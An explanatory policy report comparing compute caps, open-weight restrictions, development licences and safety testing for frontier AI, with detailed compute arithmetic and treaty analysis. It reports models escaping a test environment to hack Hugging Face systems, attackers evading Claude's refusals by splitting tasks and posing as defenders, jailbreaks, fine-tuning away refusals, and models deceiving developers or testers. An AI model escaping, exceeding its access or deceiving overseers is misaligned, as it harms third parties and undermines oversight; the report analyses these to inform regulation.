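# Compute caps, open-weight model bans, development licences and safety testing: how four proposed AI rules work and compare

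## The four rules and the risks they are meant to reduce

Governments that want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI can choose from four main rules, alone or in combination. A compute cap bans training a model with more than a set amount of computation. A restriction on open-weight models bans or limits publishing models in a form that anyone can download and run. A development licence rule requires developers to get official permission before they train or release an advanced model, and the authority can refuse permission or later withdraw it. A testing requirement makes developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and unsafe behaviour before releasing it.

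In the United States, this decision now lies with Congress. Several bills and drafts were circulating there in early December 2026, some of them bipartisan, but there was no clear consensus on which core ideas would reach a final law, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nearly all of these proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Few companies can build one. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager of a 2023 white paper, estimates that a frontier model would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in compute, and so expects regulation to burden only a handful of firms.

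### Training, weights and safeguards

A modern AI model is a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During pre-training, the first phase, a program gives the model pieces of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of such predictions, the model has learned grammar, programming languages and a fair amount of chemistry, because these help it predict text. The arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

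A model fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers therefore adjust the same weights further in post-training, using sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Post-training can add considerable skill, and it is also when developers teach a model to refuse requests such as help with a nerve agent. Ability continues to grow after post-training. Anderljung and his co-authors point out that researchers have regularly discovered new capabilities in existing models through better prompts, access to tools, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples.

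A model's trained weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and answer users' requests from there, so they can filter traffic, keep logs, close accounts or switch the model off. If a company publishes the weights, users can run and fine-tune the model on their own hardware, where the company can't see how they use it or take it back. Open release is very convenient for researchers and small firms, and Anderljung and colleagues call it an important public good for models below the frontier. They urge more restraint at the frontier because training a model is much harder than using one, so many people who could never have built a dangerous model could still run it.

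A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, while filters and account monitoring run on the company's servers. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets only the refusals, and can often remove them by fine-tuning, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Safeguards can also fail when the model runs on the company's own servers. Users have repeatedly found "jailbreaks", wordings that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and a company often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one.

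### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got round the model's refusals by splitting the operation into harmless-looking pieces and posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic could ban the accounts because the model ran on its servers. According to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, and concern about Mythos triggered the executive order of June 2026.

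Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The example is imperfect because OpenAI had asked for some hacking. However, it had not asked for an attack on another company, and no malicious user was involved.

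Both incidents involved the same skill at breaking into computers, so one test of a model's abilities can be informative about both risks. But the remedies differ. A government can reduce misuse by controlling access, because misuse requires someone hostile to get access to the model through a product, a download or a theft. Loss of control can happen without an outsider, so keeping the model away from the public does not prevent it. OpenAI had not released the model involved in the breach.

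### Five stages, from chips to users

Whether a rule can prevent a given harm depends first on when it applies. The table compares the four rules across the five stages a model passes through.

| Stage | What happens | Rules that act here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips acquired | The developer buys or rents specialised chips | None of the four directly; chip controls help to enforce a compute cap |
| 2. Training | The developer pre-trains and post-trains the model | Compute cap; development licence, if it covers training |
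| 3. Use inside the company | Staff and automated agents work with the model | Testing or licensing, but only if the law extends to internal use |
| 4. Release | The company offers the model as a service or publishes its weights | Open-weight restriction; testing; development licence, if it covers release |
| 5. Use by outsiders | Customers, or anyone with a copy, run the model | None begins here; an authority can withdraw a licence, but nobody can recall downloaded weights |

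Developers can get access to chips by renting them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A government that cannot tell who can use large numbers of chips will have trouble enforcing any limit on training.

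Internal use by the company is the stage that drafters of rules most easily overlook. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. But the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and it counts only incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Hugging Face breach meets neither condition, so it seems the bill would not cover the event that prompted it. Companies also use their models internally to help build the next ones. If that work became fully automatic, which is usually called recursive self-improvement, a company could develop a far more capable system without releasing anything.

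Newer drafts would apply earlier in a model's life. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as the strongest of three serious proposals. The original FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

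The earliest rule is not necessarily the best, because officials know least at the start. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and Anderljung and colleagues list this unpredictability first among the problems of regulating frontier AI. A compute cap therefore stops harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Tests at release provide evidence about the actual model, but by then the weights exist and could be stolen, and staff may have been using the model for months. Release is also the last point at which any rule can do much about an open-weight model. A country can only stop releases within its own reach, which is what the 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models is about.

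### Forbidding, permitting and informing

Rules that act at the same stage can still differ greatly in strictness. A law can forbid an act, require permission for it, or allow it but require information about it. One way to tell these apart is by what the developer may do if the authority does nothing. Under a prohibition it may not proceed, under a permission rule it may not proceed until an official approves, and under an information rule it may proceed once it has provided the required information.

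A power to block falls between requiring permission and requiring information. The developer may go ahead unless an official orders it to stop, so the government has to notice the danger, gather the evidence and act in time. Under the original FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before issuing an emergency order.

Compute caps prohibit certain activities and licences grant permission, while a testing rule can require either permission or disclosure. If a model must pass a test before release, the test is a form of permission. If the developer need only run the test and report the result, the rule is a duty to inform. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that falls between the two. It would require an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing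 body, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Duties to inform also depend on clear definitions of what must be reported. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Draft AI laws already differ on this. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a designed evaluation and materially raises catastrophic risk. The draft Great American AI Act leaves out the comparable scenario found in state laws, according to the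 Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company could therefore comply with that draft without reporting that its model had deceived it.

A rule can be stricter in practice than on paper. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Six weeks later CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models (reposted by ChinaTechNews.com as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it gives approvals. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration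 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute, which depends on what happens to a developer that declines.

The same training-compute figure can be used in more than one of these kinds of rule. If a statute bans training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure is a compute cap. If it instead requires developers who exceed that figure to notify the government and test the model, the figure is a compute trigger, and the training can go ahead. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 FLOP as a trigger for reporting. Confusing the two can badly distort a debate, because a trigger set too low adds some paperwork, while a cap set too low stops research.

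A trigger can also be set in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply where training costs over $100 million at US cloud prices and where an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million pays for a larger training run, so models of a given size will fall outside the law unless Congress changes the number. The revenue condition would also miss a powerful new model, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. For the federal government's own reviews, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review.

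### From the 2023 proposals to December 2026

Calls for a pause and for licences both reached a wide public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The white paper that Anderljung and his co-authors summarise, which had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, was more tentative. It suggested that licensing might be appropriate but left open whether it was warranted or feasible yet.

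Governments adopted milder rules. Biden's order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The federal government went on to oppose state attempts at regulation, but California and New York still passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents.

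The US government returned to the subject in 2026 through cybersecurity. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, before the June order, but that both the May draft and the final text ruled this out. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The companies wanted 14 days, and the final order set the limit at 30.

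After the Hugging Face breach, bans and pauses returned to national politics. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which deployment would require federal approval. Companies would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities. The ban depends on what a system can do, which inspectors cannot measure as directly as training compute.

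Six days later the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, outside auditors and review by a board committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But a halt is still an outlier among the demands. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues single out all combine evaluations with a power to block.

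As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of the four rules. The export licence that the government imposed on two Anthropic models in June was based on older law. Apart from that licence, federal oversight of frontier models before release relies on the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 and on the September accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.

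## Setting a cap on training compute

A compute cap prohibits training a model with more than a set number of operations. It acts earlier than the other three rules and looks simpler, though its drafters have to decide which operations count, how many to allow, whom to exempt and who may change the limit later. Draft treaties answer these questions in the most detail, because governments that have written compute into their rules have so far used it to trigger other requirements rather than to limit training.

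### Estimating the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate the compute of a language model before training starts, from two numbers it has to choose anyway. One is the number of parameters, another word for the weights. The other is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that the model learns to predict. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

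For every token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per weight per token. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the estimate includes only the weights in use.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

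6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The figure can also be calculated from chip records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the model above would take about 48,000 of these chips a week, though it would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. Renting them would cost around $6 million at the paper's assumed price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. The EU's guidelines accept either method, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

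Whether a developer may train a given model depends on where the law sets the cap. Two draft treaties would ban training above 10^24 FLOP: *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The second is the fullest proposal so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence until it can be done safely. The laws and bills that use compute as a trigger set much higher thresholds.

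| Rule | Line | What happens above the line | The model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaties by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Training is illegal | Forbidden, at nine times the limit |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify, test and report incidents | Below the line, at 90% of it |
| President Biden's 2023 order; California's vetoed SB 1047 | 10^26 | Duties such as reporting and safety testing | Below the line, at 9% of it |

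The treaties would therefore outlaw a model that would not trigger the extra duties that the EU and American rules attach to compute. To stay under 10^24 FLOP while training on the same 15 trillion tokens, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

The EU's threshold is less rigid than the table suggests. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on criteria other than compute (European Commission, 2025), and a company above the threshold can contest the presumption that its model poses such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP indicates that a model capable of generating language or images counts as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory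 guidelines*. The example model is well above that, so its developer would have basic duties such as publishing a summary of the training data.

### What the law counts

Chips can do the same calculation in number formats of different precision, and the less precise formats are faster. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this leaves out training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to a less precise format.

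A drafter must also say which phases of training count. The preamble to the EU's Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pre-training alone, and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model). They also argue that measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. Counting only pre-training seems reasonable for a trigger but is risky for a cap, because developers would have a strong reason to move compute into whatever phase the law ignores. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

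Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest as a compromise that the American reporting rule count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Scher and colleagues go further and treat any process that adjusts a model's weights as a training run. But they word their limits per run, while the EU counts cumulative compute. A statute that used the per-run wording would need a clause to add up successive runs, or a developer could stay under the limit by splitting training into several runs.

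Developers can also save compute by building on an existing model. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse cut compute by up to a factor of ten, so a developer working under a 10^24 cap might get a model that would otherwise have taken 10^25. Adding new weights to a trained model, instead of training a larger one from scratch, saves between 20% and 76%. The EU's guidelines count the original model's compute towards the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This only adds paperwork when the threshold is a trigger, but under a cap the same clause would outlaw every model distilled from one above the limit, however small and harmless. Drafters should copy the clause only if they intend that effect.

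The compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions, is the hardest to count. Many models do better if they can work for longer on each problem. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on an answer can typically replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. They recommend taking this into account, but neither treaty's limits do. Including it would be awkward because the amount depends on the user, so the same model could go from under the limit to over it within a day. The cost gives some protection, because the user pays for the extra compute again with every answer.

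### A ban below today's frontier

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and lets developers train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between those limits need approval, through a process much like licensing. The developer's government must report the run in advance to an international technical body, hand over all the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. The body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if they show worrying abilities.

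The lower threshold is too high to affect hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

People could keep using models trained before the agreement, even those far above the limit, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The agreement would allow continued use partly because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from running those published models, but think it feasible to prevent large modifications.

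These numbers are strikingly low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which it describes as near the frontier in 2025, took four to five times the permitted compute. MIRI did not think that even the leading models of the time could cause an irreversible catastrophe, which is the danger that matters to it.

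MIRI's main reason for such a low limit is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI system that could do AI research unaided. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text, and companies use them to forecast the results of large runs from small ones. But gains in text prediction don't correspond neatly to gains in specific abilities. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

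MIRI also wanted a margin for delay. It imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, when algorithmic progress would have made a model trained with 10^24 FLOP considerably more capable. It also thought frontier models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that if a dangerous model already exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

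Earlier treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads each. However, those governments knew fairly well what a battleship or a warhead could do. MIRI concedes that a cap of 10^24 FLOP could be too high or too low. It might be high enough for someone to build a superintelligence with the methods then available, and if it is too low it leaves "a huge amount of value on the table". The comparison to braking in fog supports caution in general, but it gives no basis for choosing between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and it leaves out the downsides of slowing down.

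### Exemptions and later changes

Miotti uses the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but proposes a much broader ban. Under his treaty, states would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the limit, for both civilian and military purposes. Applied literally, this would require people to switch off and delete the dozens of models that Scher and colleagues would let them keep. Above a second, lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safety rules such as outside audits and information security.

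The treaties also differ on who may work beyond the limit. Miotti would have governments negotiate an international agency to enforce the treaty and study highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. That research implies an exemption from the ban, although the articles on the ban and the agency do not state one. *Taking control* (2023), a policy plan, likewise proposes that a multinational body called MAGIC enforce a global cap after the United States and Britain adopt national caps. An exempt body could continue research on controlling the most capable systems, but a dangerous system could still be built there, so the whole arrangement would depend on that body's security and judgement.

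Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for ending the halt, and would not set up such a laboratory at the start. Their technical body could allow larger runs, under supervision, for particular purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Either the American or the Chinese government could block these exemptions by objecting.

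Someone also needs the authority to raise or lower the cap. Algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same compute, which is a reason to lower the cap every few years or even every year. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models above the cap are harmless, and as chips get cheaper, more small organisations will reach it.

Under Miotti's proposal, the parties review the limit at least once a year, and the agency can adjust it, or lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, so either could undo an emergency cut by withholding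 its consent. The European Union lets the Commission amend its trigger without a new law, and California's SB 1047 would have given a state agency that power from 2027. Delegating the decision in this way seems better for a statute, since a limit that took a legislature two years to revise would always be out of date.

The conditions for ending a cap are harder to write than those for tightening it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Among the options he compares, a fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can prepare for a surge in the meantime. A council of experts could decide when the risk has fallen far enough, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the experts' decision.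 Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

### Why compute, and the objection to it

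Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute. They chose to limit compute because a new model's abilities are hard to predict before training. The superintelligence ban proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar has the same problem.

Compute has several practical advantages. A developer planning a run that will cost millions has to estimate its compute in advance, so it will rarely exceed a limit by accident. Outsiders can check compute because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to cheat on in one respect, since, as Heim and Koessler note, a developer that cuts its compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could adjust its score on a particular test without making the model any safer.

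Training costs also rise with compute, so a high cap affects only rich companies. This advantage largely disappears if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size costs about a million dollars and the cap would affect start-ups and some university groups.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor guide to danger because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number. She shows that small models on a public leaderboard increasingly beat much larger ones. Aya 23, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. Better data and training methods explain much of this, and a FLOP count measures neither. If lawmakers do use a threshold, Hooker recommends adjusting it automatically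 to the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, exactly as much as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. A small model can therefore outperform a large one without having used less compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends thresholds on the grounds that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

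But Hooker's broader point still holds, and Heim and Koessler concede most of it. More compute tends to go with lower prediction error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but each of these correlations is loose. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that it should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, while tests of the model itself should determine what the developer must do. They add that stricter requirements should have higher compute thresholds.

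Much of the published case for compute thresholds supports using them as triggers. A drafter cannot simply reuse it to defend a ban, which does far more harm when it catches a harmless model. A ban at 10^24 FLOP attaches the strictest possible requirement to the lowest of the main thresholds, the opposite of what Heim and Koessler advise. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* similarly argues that compute was good enough for getting a few companies to talk to the government, but would probably be ineffective for rules that impose real burdens.

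Supporters of a cap have one strong reply, which is that tests can only measure a model that exists, and by then, MIRI argues, it may be too late to contain it. They would rather have a crude measure that works before training than a precise one that comes after the damage. Whether this is convincing depends on how likely a single training run is to produce a model nobody can contain. Waiting for test results adds little risk if a developer can test a new model safely inside a secure facility and delete it if necessary, but it could be fatal if the model could deceive its testers or escape.

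A middle option is to test a model during training, which Scher and colleagues rely on for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would have to explain why the same method could not be trusted somewhat above 10^24 FLOP. Their best answer is probably that abilities can jump unpredictably between two checks, so the checks are safe only when there is a wide margin.

### Limiting data centres instead

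A government can also restrict compute indirectly, by limiting the buildings that house the chips. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. Senator Sanders introduced it in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling.

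The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before release, and ensure that workers share in the gains. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or going ahead without the consent of the communities affected. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Since the United States has not passed such laws, hardly any country would qualify at first.

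*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as slowing AI down so that democracy can catch up, and lists more than 100 local moratoriums already in force. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described the federal bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless someone introduces it again.

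The moratorium is a blunt way to limit training. Buildings determine how fast a company can compute, but a cap limits the total computation used for one model, and a company with a fixed number of chips can increase that total by training for longer. If each H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 20-megawatt site holds about 14,000 chips. Running at half their rated speed, they would finish the example model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days and reach 10^26 FLOP in five and a half months. The largest existing data centres are many times this size, and the bill would let them keep running.

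Unlike a training cap, the moratorium would also restrict the ordinary use of AI. Data centres run AI services as well as training models, so a freeze on building would make existing services scarcer and more expensive as demand grew. The moratorium is much easier to enforce than a cap, however, because a building site is hard to hide and inspectors don't have to know what the chips are calculating. It would slow the growth of the largest training runs over several years. But its sponsors also designed it to deal with jobs, electricity prices and the environment, and for someone concerned only with catastrophic risk it is mainly a way to press Congress to require approval before release.

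### What a cap would achieve, and what it would cost

A cap protects against loss of control earlier than any rule that begins at release, because it stops companies from training models above the limit. A company then cannot use such a model internally, have it stolen or discover too late that it has broken out of a test. A release rule would have applied too late to stop the models that attacked Hugging Face. A cap could have prevented that attack if it had been in force before the models were trained and they were above the limit.

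A cap adopted now would not affect models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, and their 2025 plan assumes that this is acceptably safe. If existing models turn out to be able to automate AI research, limiting new training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how companies run their models.

Finke observes that even a cap set below the amounts of compute in common use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, the most contentious part of their agreement. Without these restrictions, a cap delays progress by an amount that depends on how fast algorithms improve, whether inspectors can verify compliance, and how many countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped,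 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A cap helps least against the misuse of existing models. Criminals can keep using products already on sale and weights they have already downloaded. The limit on further training wouldn't stop them from removing a model's refusals either, because this takes so little compute. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of chosen examples would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring begins under the MIRI agreement. A cap can keep the next generation of attackers' tools, including open-weight models that no government could later recall, from being much better than the present one. This is useful particularly for biological weapons, where today's models may fall short of what an attacker needs. But a cap would also hold back the models that defenders use to find and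 repair weaknesses.

A cap would give up large, certain benefits to avoid an uncertain harm. Set at 10^24 FLOP, it would rule out better general models for medicine, science, programming and all other fields, with exceptions only for narrow uses that officials approve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge further drawbacks: losses for industry and financial markets, an end to the American lead in AI, the leak of secrets through inspections, and new powers that a government could abuse. They accept these because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction too high, and they report that many experts put the chance at around that level. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

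Someone who believes the danger is that great and could come from a single training run can reasonably support a low cap. If the probability is much smaller, the same cap is hard to defend, because nearly every model it stopped would have been harmless. A drafter who is unsure could set the cap above the largest run so far, which gives up far less and still prevents a sudden leap in scale. But this allows another generation of models at today's largest scale, built with better methods, and nobody can say beforehand that they will be safe.

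## Enforcing a compute cap and keeping it effective

A cap's effectiveness depends on how well officials can find out who is training above it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three rely on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be good enough for a threshold that only triggers further obligations, but under a cap, developers who report honestly may have to end their projects.

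The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore control the chips. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, monitor large clusters and check that nobody uses them for forbidden training. They would also restrict research that could defeat the cap, and act against states that refuse to join. Governments could start finding and tracking chips with the tools they have, but checking what the chips compute is harder and partly depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

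### Finding the chips that already exist

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, register it and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Most large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

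The number 16 follows from the cap of 10^24 FLOP. An H100 training in an 8-bit format at half its rated speed performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15. For 16 of them, the time to reach the cap is:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

An unregistered cluster of this size would have to run continuously for two years to complete one forbidden training run. A cluster twice the size would take half as long. The table gives the times Scher and colleagues calculate for each cluster size and their view of how hard each is to find.

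| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

If the law required registration only above 1,000 chips, the owner of a slightly smaller cluster could finish a forbidden run in under two weeks without registering anything. A cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore forces governments to look for clusters of a size they are bad at finding. A higher cap makes this much easier, because the same two-year margin requires registration only from 160 chips at 10^25 FLOP and from 1,600 at 10^26. A cap set above the largest run so far would be a weaker rule, but a government could probably enforce it.

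Satellites can find the largest sites from their size, heat and power lines. To find smaller clusters, officials would compare owners' declarations with the sales records of chip makers and distributors, interview technicians, pay people to hand in chips and investigate smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

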